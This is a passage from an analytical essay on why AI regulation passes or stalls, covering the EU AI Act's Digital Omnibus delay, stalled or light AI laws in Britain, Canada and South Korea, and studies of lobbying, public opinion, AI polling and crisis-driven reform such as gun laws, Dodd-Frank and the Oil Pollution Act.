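The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts on 2 August 2028.

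The official explanation for the delay is a lack of capacity. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities in the amendment's recitals, the introductory passages that give the reasons for a law. The Act mostly describes outcomes, and the standards were supposed to give companies concrete steps. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), considered the delay necessary because companies had no clear path to compliance.

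The rival explanation is that businesses wanted relief from the rules and got it. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it proposed the Act. Every type of organisation expressed concerns about AI and accepted some mandatory rules, but businesses worried less and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, public policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that the changes reflect a growing political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. That debate would have existed even if every standard had been ready on time.

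The duties that legislators chose to postpone help distinguish between the explanations. Legislators left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, although these bind some of the richest companies in the world. They also kept most transparency duties, banned systems designed to produce intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate and to impose recurring penalties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A lobby that could dictate terms is unlikely to have chosen this package. The longest delays fell on the duties that depended most on missing standards, as the capacity explanation implies.

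Other details fit the lobbying explanation better. Legislators set fixed dates for the duties instead of tying them to the publication of the standards, so companies get the extra time even if the standards arrive early. Businesses may also have helped delay the standards, since their experts sit on the committees that write them. The Commission presented the wider package as a way to cut companies' costs, which is a different aim from waiting until the authorities are ready.

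Neither industry nor digital-rights groups claim to have won the dispute over the EU's digital rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thinks the EU is relaxing the rules too slowly, while digital-rights groups think it has gone too far. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

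Most likely, some delay was hard to avoid because the standards weren't ready, and business pressure affected its length and the political language around it. A better test will come in December 2027. If the standards exist by then and legislators postpone the duties again, the capacity explanation will have failed.

Whatever caused the delay, the EU passed the most demanding AI law in the world without the standards it needed, so a lack of technical means did not prevent enactment. The missing standards did delay part of the law from taking effect by at least 16 months, and they gave opponents a credible reason to reopen the text.

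### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain is the hardest case for the capacity view. In 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading AI companies and universities and gained access to some of the most powerful models for testing. In 2024 the Labour Party won a large majority after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop such models. By late 2026 its government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. It had the expertise and the votes, and a British government with a secure majority faces few veto players.

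The coalition explanation is more convincing than the capacity view. Ministers wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with an American administration that opposes strict rules, and few voters would punish them for waiting. A defender of the capacity view could reply that the institute's work, testing models for dangerous abilities, is different from defining legal duties, and that Parliament's time is limited. But Britain has professional legislative drafters, and a government that badly wants a bill can usually find time for it.

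A capable institute may even make a law less likely, though this is speculative. Companies that cooperate voluntarily can argue that a law is unnecessary, and ministers can point to the institute when critics ask what they are doing about AI.

Canada's government introduced its AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that would also have reformed privacy law. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended every unfinished government bill.

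Poor drafting may be part of the reason this bill moved slowly. The original text imposed duties on "high-impact" systems but left the term to be defined in later regulations. Critics also objected that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill. In late 2023 ministers proposed extensive amendments, so the committee had to examine a text that its sponsors were still rewriting.

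The coalition explanation starts with the Liberals' lack of a majority. They needed another party's votes in committee and in the House, while some companies found the bill too burdensome and many civil society groups found it too weak. Opponents of the privacy provisions could also hold up the AI provisions, because both were in one bill. Poor drafting and minority government probably reinforced each other, since each gap in the bill gave somebody a reason to ask for more time. A majority government might have passed the vague bill and filled the gaps afterwards.

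South Korea's National Assembly passed a broad law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. It did so with hardly any opposition, only weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The Act took effect in January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties such as labelling AI-generated content and managing risk in high-impact systems.

A compromise explains the near-unanimous vote well. Companies got government support and a single national framework, and legislators of both main parties could claim to have promoted AI and made it safer. In exchange, they accepted a light law that capped fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that would spend more than that on compliance could save money by paying the fine, even if officials caught every offender.

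South Korea has an experienced science and technology ministry, which could prepare the detailed rules while the presidency was in crisis. The Act left many of those details to a later decree. When the Act took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year so that companies could prepare. As in the EU, legislators passed the law before everyone was ready to apply it, which led to leniency and delay.

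### Whether weak capacity stops a law from passing

Most of this evidence suggests that weak government capacity hinders regulation more after enactment than before it. Legislators can approve a duty quickly and leave the hiring, testing and standards for later, as the New Deal Congress did with industry and the EU did with high-risk AI. Britain's government, by contrast, had unusual technical capacity but no AI law. These cases differ too much to give a precise estimate of capacity's effect, but they are enough to reject the idea that capacity alone decides whether regulation becomes law.

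Drafting capacity is a partial exception because it must exist before the vote, and Canada's bill probably suffered from a lack of it. A study of bills would also miss some failures, because a legislator without staff may never propose anything. The poorer Democratic states in the Brookings study could be examples. However, American states introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, and legislators can copy text from one another, so a shortage of drafts does not explain why about nine in ten fail.

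Enforcement capacity can also affect a bill before a vote through its cost. A bill that creates a new agency has a visible cost, and in California it must pass the committee that decides which costly proposals go forward. Opponents who cannot attack a bill's popular aim can object to its budget or argue that no agency is ready to run the law. Sponsors may respond by removing the agency, in which case weak capacity weakens the law rather than defeating it.

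Government capacity also partly depends on politics. A coalition that loses the vote on a law can still oppose its funding, and even the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, depends on political decisions about its budget. Legislators can also treat a lack of readiness as a reason to start again, as Colorado's did when they delayed and then replaced their AI law. An agency may therefore be understaffed because the country lacks specialists or because someone chose not to hire them.

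Researchers could answer that question better with records of what governments spend. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* proposes an indicator for its own field that would record dedicated enforcement units, staff, funding, caseloads and published outcomes. With similar figures for AI, researchers could check whether states with more capable agencies passed more laws or only enforced them more. If capacity matters mainly after a law passes, staffing before the vote should predict fines and investigations much better than it predicts enactment.

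People who want a strong law have to decide whether to insist on funding when it makes the bill harder to pass. Suppose an unfunded bill has a 30% chance of passing and would achieve 30% of its purpose, while a funded one would achieve 90%. The unfunded bill's expected benefit is 9% of the full benefit, so the funded bill is the better choice if its chance of passing is above 10%. The case for the unfunded bill would be stronger if legislators usually added the money later, as supporters of small first steps hope.

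## Whether broad public support changes law against organised opposition

If organised opponents usually win, a bill's popularity should have little effect on whether it passes. If public attention can overcome their opposition, popularity should improve a bill's chances once voters care about the issue. Political scientists have tested versions of both predictions on thousands of proposals, almost none of them about AI.

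### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

A fair test of lobbying has to start with issues chosen before anyone knows how they will end. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) randomly chose 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government and followed them from 1999 to 2002. They grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into "sides". In a lecture on the project, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, Baumgartner (2008) counted 214 sides, a little over two per issue.

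The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff, and gathered public information on 2,221 major participants, according to UNC Endeavors. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* reports that the team recorded each interest group's members, budget, revenue, employees, hired lobbyists, and spending on lobbying and political action committees. They then compared these resources with who got what they wanted.

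About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and the better-funded side did not reliably win. One reason is that well-funded groups often opposed each other, as the Progressive Policy Institute notes in its discussion of the book. For example, a proposal to cut drug prices might set pharmaceutical companies against insurers.

Another reason is that the advantage may come from defending the present law rather than from spending. Suppose the richer side defends the present law in five fights and attacks it in five others, and the law survives 60% of the time whatever anyone spends. The richer side then wins three of its defences and two of its attacks. That is half its fights, so spending appears to make no difference, even though defending the present law is an advantage. An AI company that opposes new duties would start with that advantage even if safety groups could match its budget.

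The study is a limited test of public support because Baumgartner and colleagues chose issues that someone was lobbying on, and most such issues are too obscure for polls. The weak link between resources and outcomes also doesn't prove that lobbying is useless, since companies may spend most on the fights they expect to lose. Four years is also a short time to follow an issue. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes the book's finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, so some of the failures were probably delays.

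### How often popular proposals become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years. It made about 30% of the changes that had narrow majority support and about 43% of those that had 80% support.

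A 43% success rate is low for proposals that four fifths of the public support, but it is far higher than the rate for individual bills. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for computer forecasts of policy, counts 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. The two rates measure different things, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that are already prominent, and a proposal can fail in nine bills and succeed in the tenth. The 43% rate is the better guide to the chances of an idea that campaigners will keep bringing back, while the 2.5% rate is the better guide for a single bill.

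Gilens and Page became famous for the stronger claim that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. They based it on separate estimates of the influence of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens, business groups and mass-membership groups. If they are right, public support for AI regulation hardly matters unless affluent people happen to share it.

Separating these influences is difficult because people with different incomes mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of 1,779 proposals. The rich won 53% of the roughly 180 disagreements, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the rich may have had no advantage.

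Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that Gilens and Page's method would tend to underestimate the influence of average citizens even if that influence were large. He also pointed out that their model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. This suggests that a proposal's fate depended mostly on factors outside the model, even if the affluent had most of the public's influence.

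In his earlier work, Gilens got round the problem of similar preferences by looking only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. In the newest critique, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this step can hide poorer people's influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses when researchers combine them.

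Suppose a proposal's chance of adoption is half the average of its support among rich and poor, plus ten percentage points, for whatever reason, if the rich like it more. Apart from those ten points, an extra point of support among the poor helps a proposal as much as an extra point among the rich. A proposal with 70% support among the rich and 30% among the poor has a 35% chance, and one with the figures reversed has a 25% chance. A researcher who compared only these two would see adoption fall as support among the poor rose, and might wrongly conclude that politicians ignored the poor.

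The ten-point bonus still looks like an advantage for the rich. The statistician Andrew Gelman put a similar objection to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), and doubted that the political conclusions changed much. Enns replied that the bonus also applied to proposals most affluent people opposed. In 1981, for example, 24% of them favoured supplying weapons to Communist China, compared with 12% of the low-income group. It is odd to say that the affluent gain when a policy most of them oppose becomes more likely. Gelman and Enns agreed that the data cannot show the influence of the very rich. The "affluent" in this research are at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000. The executives and investors who fund campaigns over AI law have far higher incomes.

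For AI policy, whether public support counts when business objects matters more than whether politicians listen to the middle class or the affluent. Enns's article also has some evidence on this. He considers the preferences of different income groups too similar in these data to separate their influence, so he treated the public as a whole and added the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. In his model, moving public support from the lowest level in the data to the highest multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22. Moving business groups from one end of their scale to the other multiplies the odds by about 11, and the same move for mass-membership groups multiplies them by about 3.

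The difference between the estimated effects of public and business support is small enough to be chance, and Enns says he cannot know whether the model is correct. Politicians may shape public opinion as well as follow it. Still, the estimates suggest that public support helps a proposal but is not enough on its own. In this model, the proposals that business opposes most would need public support higher by about three quarters of its full range to have the same chance of becoming law as those that business favours most.

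These results also help explain a puzzle from the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying resources had no consistent effect, while Gilens and Page found that organised business had substantial influence. The two teams measured different things, and a business group's position can predict the outcome even if its spending does not, particularly if the group usually defends the present law.

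### When state law matches majority opinion

National data cover only one Congress, so they can't easily show how institutions affect the influence of public opinion. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared 39 policies across the 50 states in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Few polls have enough respondents in small states like Wyoming, so Lax and Phillips combined national surveys with census data to estimate opinion in each state. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

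Public support can strongly affect policy even when policy matches majority opinion only half the time, as a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question. Suppose all ten states in a region favour a policy, and the five with 80% support adopt it while the five with 60% do not. Policy matches the majority in only half the states, but the level of support explains which states adopted it. Lax and Phillips found that more support for a policy made a state considerably more likely to have it, even after they allowed for other influences, but that a simple majority was often not enough.

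Other measures give somewhat better results. In a study of ten high-profile issues across the 50 states, Matsusaka found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time. Matsusaka (2025) later found that individual legislators voted with the majority 66% of the time. The difference makes sense because a popular bill that stays in committee leaves the law at odds with the majority without any legislator voting against it.

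Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention, as the attention view predicts. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, found that the match had improved in some respects, and that states were more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was lopsided. However, prominent issues differ from obscure ones in other ways. A policy may be prominent because politicians have already decided to fight over it, in which case the attention is partly a result of the policy's chances of becoming law.

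Lax and Phillips found that the professionalism of the legislature was also among the largest influences, according to their summary in Good Authority. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear link between professionalism and the adoption of AI laws, but they had only 27 laws to study. Better-staffed legislatures might pass no more AI laws than others and still be better at passing the ones the public wants.

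### What lobbying did to a climate bill

Many popular bills would often fail even without any lobbying, so counting failures cannot show how much lobbying reduced their chances. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimates this effect for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The bill passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate the next year.

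Meng and Rode first estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose. They used an online prediction market, where people could buy a contract that paid out if the United States adopted such a system. The contract's price gave a daily estimate of the bill's chances, which they compared with companies' share prices. For example, if a coal company's shares fall by 0.5% more than the market's general movement would explain when the bill's estimated chance rises by ten percentage points, investors seem to expect that its passage would cost the company about 5% of its value.

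Meng and Rode then combined these stakes with lobbying spending records. If a company would lose $100 million from the bill, spending another $1 million on lobbying is worthwhile only if it cuts the bill's chances of passing by at least one percentage point. The level at which a company stops spending therefore shows roughly how effective it thinks the next dollar would be. With a model of how companies on both sides would behave, they could estimate the bill's chances if nobody had lobbied.

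They concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%. This is the net effect of lobbying by companies that expected to gain from the bill and companies that expected to lose, so opponents alone lowered its chance by more than 13 points. But even without lobbying the bill had a 45% chance of failing, so its defeat can't be attributed to lobbyists with any confidence.

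The estimate depends on several assumptions. Share prices provide no information about private companies or campaign groups, the prediction market was small, and companies may misjudge what their lobbying achieves. Still, the method is one of the few that estimate how much opponents affected a single bill. Researchers could try it on a federal AI bill, although many important AI developers have spent years as private companies, and the share price of a firm like Microsoft depends on far more than AI law.

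Meng and Rode also calculated that a different distribution of the permits could have made the bill more likely to survive. This supports the coalition view, since a sponsor can give valuable permits to companies that would otherwise fight the bill. Under a fixed cap, giving permits away leaves total emissions unchanged. An AI safety bill has no obvious equivalent. Its sponsor can offer exemptions or protection from lawsuits, but these may weaken the duties the bill imposes.

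### What polls on AI regulation measure

People who expect public support to help AI bills point first to polls that show very large majorities. A typical example is the 2026 poll that Mitchell reported, in which more than 80% of likely voters supported guardrails. But respondents had an easy choice, because the alternative was no restrictions at all, which few people like the sound of, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a licence for every large model.

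Support for AI rules falls a little when people are told of a mild drawback. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When told that keeping such rules might mean developing AI more slowly, 80% still wanted them, while 9% preferred speed. People who are nervous about AI may not see slower development as a drawback, so this is a weak test of how firm their support is.

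The Pew Research Center asked a different question that year, whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of the respondents, 58% chose not far enough and 21% chose too far. This is still a clear majority, but much smaller than 97%, and a fifth chose neither.

Support for an AI bill can fall from a majority to a minority when a poll describes the bill more harshly, as rival polls on California's SB 1047 showed in 2024. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Between 59% and 70% supported it across three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents about a new regulatory agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups,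 and companies that might leave the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

Neither description was neutral, so neither figure measures the bill's actual support. In a campaign, voters would hear both accounts or, more likely, neither. The gap between the figures suggests that many people had no firm opinion about the bill, so an organised opponent with money for advertising would have a good chance of changing some minds. Support for the general idea of regulation seems much firmer than support for any particular bill.

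These polls measure which side people favour, not how much the issue matters to them. Through 2025, when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, technology of any kind rarely drew more than about 1% of responses, far behind the economy, immigration and the government itself. AI has had much more political coverage since, so it may rank higher now. The question may also understate concern, because voters can name only one or two problems but may still punish a legislator over one they didn't name.

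A better poll would name the main duty a law would impose and its main drawback, include an argument from each side, and then ask whether respondents would change their vote over the issue. A committee chair would learn more from the answer to that last question than from another poll showing 80% support for guardrails.

### Eleven AI measures

Le and colleagues included a small retrospective test of whether public concern and low cost to industry predict which AI rules pass. They scored eleven real measures from 0 to 1 for public salience, based on polls from 2024 and 2025, and rated the cost of each as low, medium or high.

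| Measure | Salience | Industry cost | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfake ban or disclosure | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| Anti-discrimination law | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Facial recognition ban | 0.53 | High | No |
| Executive order on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
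| Transparency rules for general AI models | 0.50 | High | Yes |
| Comprehensive federal law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Voluntary company commitments, as binding rules | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Frontier licence with liability | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law | 0.40 | High | No |

All three highly salient, low-cost measures succeeded. Le and colleagues describe the five costly, less salient measures as favoured by experts. Four of these failed. They attribute the success of the fifth, a set of transparency rules for general AI models, to a strong regulatory culture in the region that adopted it.

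The pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence. Six of the eleven measures succeeded, so three picked at random would all have succeeded about 12% of the time. Le and colleagues also chose the measures and rated the costs themselves, presumably knowing the outcomes. Knowing that a bill failed after a fierce industry campaign makes it easy to rate the bill as costly.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Le and colleagues count the voluntary commitments as a failure because they did not become binding, but elsewhere in the same appendix they treat voluntary commitments as easy to adopt. The salience scores mostly reflect how many people worry about a subject, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, not how many would base their vote on it. Some of the decisions also came before the opinion polls.

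The larger problem is that no measure in the list had both high salience and a high cost to industry. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of popularity from the effect of low cost, and it contains no example of public concern overcoming strong opposition. Le and colleagues put the test in an appendix about an earlier version of their system and say they do not claim its findings as results of the paper.

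A more useful test would take every AI bill introduced in a few states and have researchers who don't know the outcomes rate each bill's costs. The sample would need enough bills that are both costly and popular to allow a comparison. A strict bill on chatbots for children, opposed by the large developers, would be a good one to include.

### A popular AI bill that industry opposes

Some of these figures allow a rough estimate for a national AI proposal with 80% support. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals with that much support had a 43% chance of adoption within four years. In Enns's model, moving business groups from the middle of the scale to the hostile end cuts the odds of adoption by about 70%, which would lower a 43% probability to about 19%. If opponents also persuaded enough voters to reduce support to a narrow majority, the probability would start at 30% and fall to about 12%.

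The real chance could easily be half or double these figures, because the 43% already averages over proposals that business liked and disliked, the data end in 2002, and Congress has become more polarised since. Even with this uncertainty, a popular proposal that business strongly opposes is likely to fail within four years, but it has a much better chance than the typical AI bill.

On the same figures, splitting the opposition helps more than gaining public support. Moving business from hostile to the middle of the scale raises the chance of success from 19% to 43%. Raising public support from a narrow majority to 80%, with business still hostile, adds only about seven percentage points. Campaigners who already have a large majority in the polls would therefore probably do better to find companies that can accept the bill, or to make existing supporters care more about it, than to push support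 from 80% to 85%.

The difficulty of changing policy can also protect regulation. If most campaigns to change policy fail, that applies to companies that want Congress to override state AI laws as well as to safety groups that want new federal ones. When the Senate voted on the moratorium, public opinion favoured leaving the states free to regulate AI, which was already the status quo. A federal safety bill would change the status quo, and its supporters have only public opinion to help them unless part of the industry joins them.

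## Whether crises and AI incidents turn pressure into law

A disaster can suddenly make voters care about an issue and make it harder for politicians to leave the law alone. Many people who want AI regulation therefore expect it to follow the first serious accident. Economists have tested a similar belief about economic reform, and political scientists have studied what legislatures do after shootings, oil spills and financial crashes. These studies suggest that a shock often gets legislators to act, but that what they do depends on who holds power and which proposals are ready.

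### The crisis hypothesis

In economics, the crisis hypothesis is the idea that bad times bring reform. Alesina and Drazen's war-of-attrition model gives one reason to believe it, since a crisis makes waiting more harmful and may push the side it hurts more to concede sooner.

Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli showed in 1993 that a crisis can even leave a country better off. If a deficit costs a country 2 units a year and its parties would argue about it for ten years, the total cost is 20. A crisis that raises the cost to 5 a year but forces an agreement after two years costs only 10.

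The economist Dani Rodrik described another mechanism, in which a government attaches other measures to its emergency package and legislators pass them all because delay would be very harmful. A law that follows a crisis may therefore have little to do with its cause.

The hypothesis can easily become circular. If one government reforms when inflation reaches 200% and another does nothing at the same rate, a supporter can say that only the first crisis was severe enough. Rodrik considered the argument almost impossible to refute in this form. The belief that Congress will regulate AI after a bad enough accident has the same flaw, because whenever Congress does nothing after an accident, a supporter can say that the accident was not bad enough.

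In *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), Drazen and William Easterly proposed a testable version of the claim that crises lead to reform. They asked whether the countries in the worst condition later did better than those in moderately bad condition. For example, if inflation falls from 2,000% to 70% in one country and from 60% to 50% in another, the first may simply have recovered part of the way. If the first country's inflation instead falls to 10%, below the second's, this suggests that its crisis led to a reform that the milder problem did not.

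They found such reversals for inflation and for the black market premium, the extra price people pay for foreign currency outside official channels, but not for economic growth, government deficits or the current account. Mahmalat, an economist whose doctoral thesis reviews this research, points out that even the positive results held only at extreme values, above 1,000%.

Inflation of that size may also be a special case. It destroys a currency, so it has to end somehow, while a country can live with slow growth or a moderate deficit for decades. The AI incidents so far are more like slow growth or a moderate deficit than hyperinflation.

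### Which governments act in a crisis

In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) asked what kind of government makes use of a crisis. They studied a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003, and counted a country as in crisis if its deficit exceeded 4.75% of GDP or its inflation exceeded about 14%, which put it in the worst quarter of their data.

A deficit crisis was associated with a deficit cut over the next year of about 3.4% of GDP in countries with a directly elected president and about 1.5% in countries without one. Presidential systems had slightly smaller deficits during crises on average, so larger deficits don't explain their larger cuts. After four years the difference had narrowed, with cuts of about 5.3% in presidential systems and 4.0% in the others.

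Other measures of a strong government gave similar results. Where the president's or prime minister's party also controlled the legislature, the first-year cut was about 1.1% of GDP larger. Alesina and colleagues also used a seven-point scale of legal and political limits on the executive. Their estimates imply that a crisis was associated with a cut of about 3.6% under the least constrained executives and 1.2% under the most constrained.

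They also found that countries were more likely to stabilise their finances just after an election, when the losing side has less reason to hold out.

These findings fit veto player theory, since a crisis has more effect where fewer people can block the response. But the study measured falling deficits and inflation, not laws. An unusually large deficit tends to shrink the following year even if the government does nothing. This probably explains part of the average improvement, but it does not easily explain why some political systems improved more than others. Alesina and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate throughout their data.

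The American government is a mixed case. It has a powerful president but also the filibuster, and after the midterm elections the president's party will control neither chamber of Congress from January 2027. If the findings carry over to AI, a crisis in 2027 would be more likely to produce a law in a state controlled by one party than at the federal level.

### Why the evidence is inconclusive

Mahmalat and Curran (2018) reviewed the research in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* and concluded that nobody yet fully understands how crises lead to reform. The version of the review in Mahmalat's thesis covers 19 studies and finds the evidence inconclusive for many of the most widely discussed links, such as the one between inflation and financial reform.

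One problem is that most studies define a crisis by a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 14% inflation, a rate of 15% counts as a crisis in both Germany and Argentina, though it would alarm Germans and might relieve Argentinians. Mahmalat and Curran argue that a crisis changes politics only if people see it as one and blame the existing policy, since a government that considers its policy sound can wait for conditions to improve.

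Whether regulation becomes stricter or looser after a crisis also depends on the kind of crisis. One of the 19 studies, by Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody, covered 35 countries from 1973 to 1996. Governments tended to loosen financial regulation after a balance of payments crisis, when a country struggles to pay for imports or service its foreign debts, and to tighten it after a banking crisis. Recessions and high inflation had no clear effect.

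### Gun laws after mass shootings

Research on American gun laws shows this problem more clearly. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied state gun legislation from 1990 to 2014, comparing changes after mass shootings in the affected states with changes in other states over the same period. In an article written after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Poliquin puts the total at more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws.

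A mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills over the next year in the state where it happened. The effect was larger when the press covered the shooting more heavily. Per death, mass shootings prompted dozens of times as many bills as ordinary gun homicides, which kill far more people. Legislators therefore seem to respond more to attention than to total harm.

Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant change in the laws that Democratic legislatures passed, and no significant increase overall in laws that tightened restrictions.

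A rise in the number of bills is weak evidence that a law is coming. The data average about 16 firearm bills per state per year, so a 15% increase adds two or three. Just under 16% of the bills became law, which is close to the normal rate for state bills on all subjects. Even if the additional bills passed at the same rate, one shooting would lead to fewer than 0.5 additional laws on average.

The new laws make sense if a shooting draws legislators' attention to guns without changing what they want. Suppose a state's gun laws have a strictness of 5 and its legislature would prefer 3, but has spent its time on schools and taxes. A shooting puts guns at the top of the agenda, and the legislature loosens the law to 3. Its members may sincerely believe that more armed citizens could have stopped the killer. Both coalitions can use the same event to support their positions, because each already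 has its own account of what went wrong.

A shock can also mobilise opponents outside the legislature. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. But Poliquin told the magazine he expected supporters of gun control to be better informed and better prepared with specific proposals after future shootings than after past ones.

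Some later events support him. Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle and tightened other gun restrictions within weeks of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland. Congress passed a modest federal gun law with votes from both parties a month after the Uvalde shooting. These cases aren't in the data and don't overturn an average over 25 years, but they show that a governing party doesn't always use a shock to pass what it already wanted.

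An AI incident could help the coalition that wants light, uniform rules. A Congress that wanted to override state AI laws might respond to an attack by declaring AI a matter of national security and barring states from regulating it. The comparison with gun policy is imperfect because guns divide the parties much more cleanly than AI does, so it is harder to predict from party control alone what a legislature would do after an AI disaster.

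### The financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules, though banks fought many of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later. The Act created an agency to protect consumers of financial products, limited banks' trading with their own money and gave regulators new powers to close large failing firms.

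The 2008 financial crisis hurt far more people than any mass shooting. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and millions of families lost their homes. Large banks had accepted public money to survive, so they were poorly placed to argue against regulation. Supporters of regulation also had some proposals ready, including a consumer agency for financial products that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had suggested in 2007.

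Supporters also had the votes, because Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers. The House passed its first version without any Republican votes, and the final Senate vote was 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favour. Even after the worst financial crisis in 70 years, negotiators dropped a $19 billion charge on banks to keep the support of one of those three senators.

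Dodd-Frank therefore resembles the gun laws in that the governing party used a shock to move the law in the direction it already favoured. A Republican Congress would probably also have passed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, but there is little reason to think its version would have been as strict.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a better example of a shock that changed what a governing party would accept. After Enron collapsed, the Republican House passed a mild bill on company accounting in April. In late June, when the Senate had a stronger text ready, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed a law that was much stricter than the House bill and had almost unanimous support in both chambers. A second scandal may thus have more effect than the first if it comes while legislators are already working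 on a bill.

A well-managed emergency can also reduce the pressure for reform. Mahmalat quotes the economist Nouriel Roubini and his co-author Stephen Mihm, who wrote that governments had handled the 2008 crisis more skillfully than the Depression, and that the push for deep reform weakened as a result. An AI company that quickly repairs the damage its models cause may also weaken pressure for regulation.

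### What makes an event a focusing event

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change policy and others do not. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group. The public learns of the event at about the same time as policymakers, so insiders have little chance to settle how to describe the problem before others get involved.

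Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found few organised groups demanding new rules after hurricanes and earthquakes, and the discussion mostly stayed among technical experts. An event does little to produce new rules when no organised coalition is pushing for them.

Oil spills were different because environmental groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, partly because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and people across the country saw photographs of oil-covered birds and otters. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep stricter liability rules.

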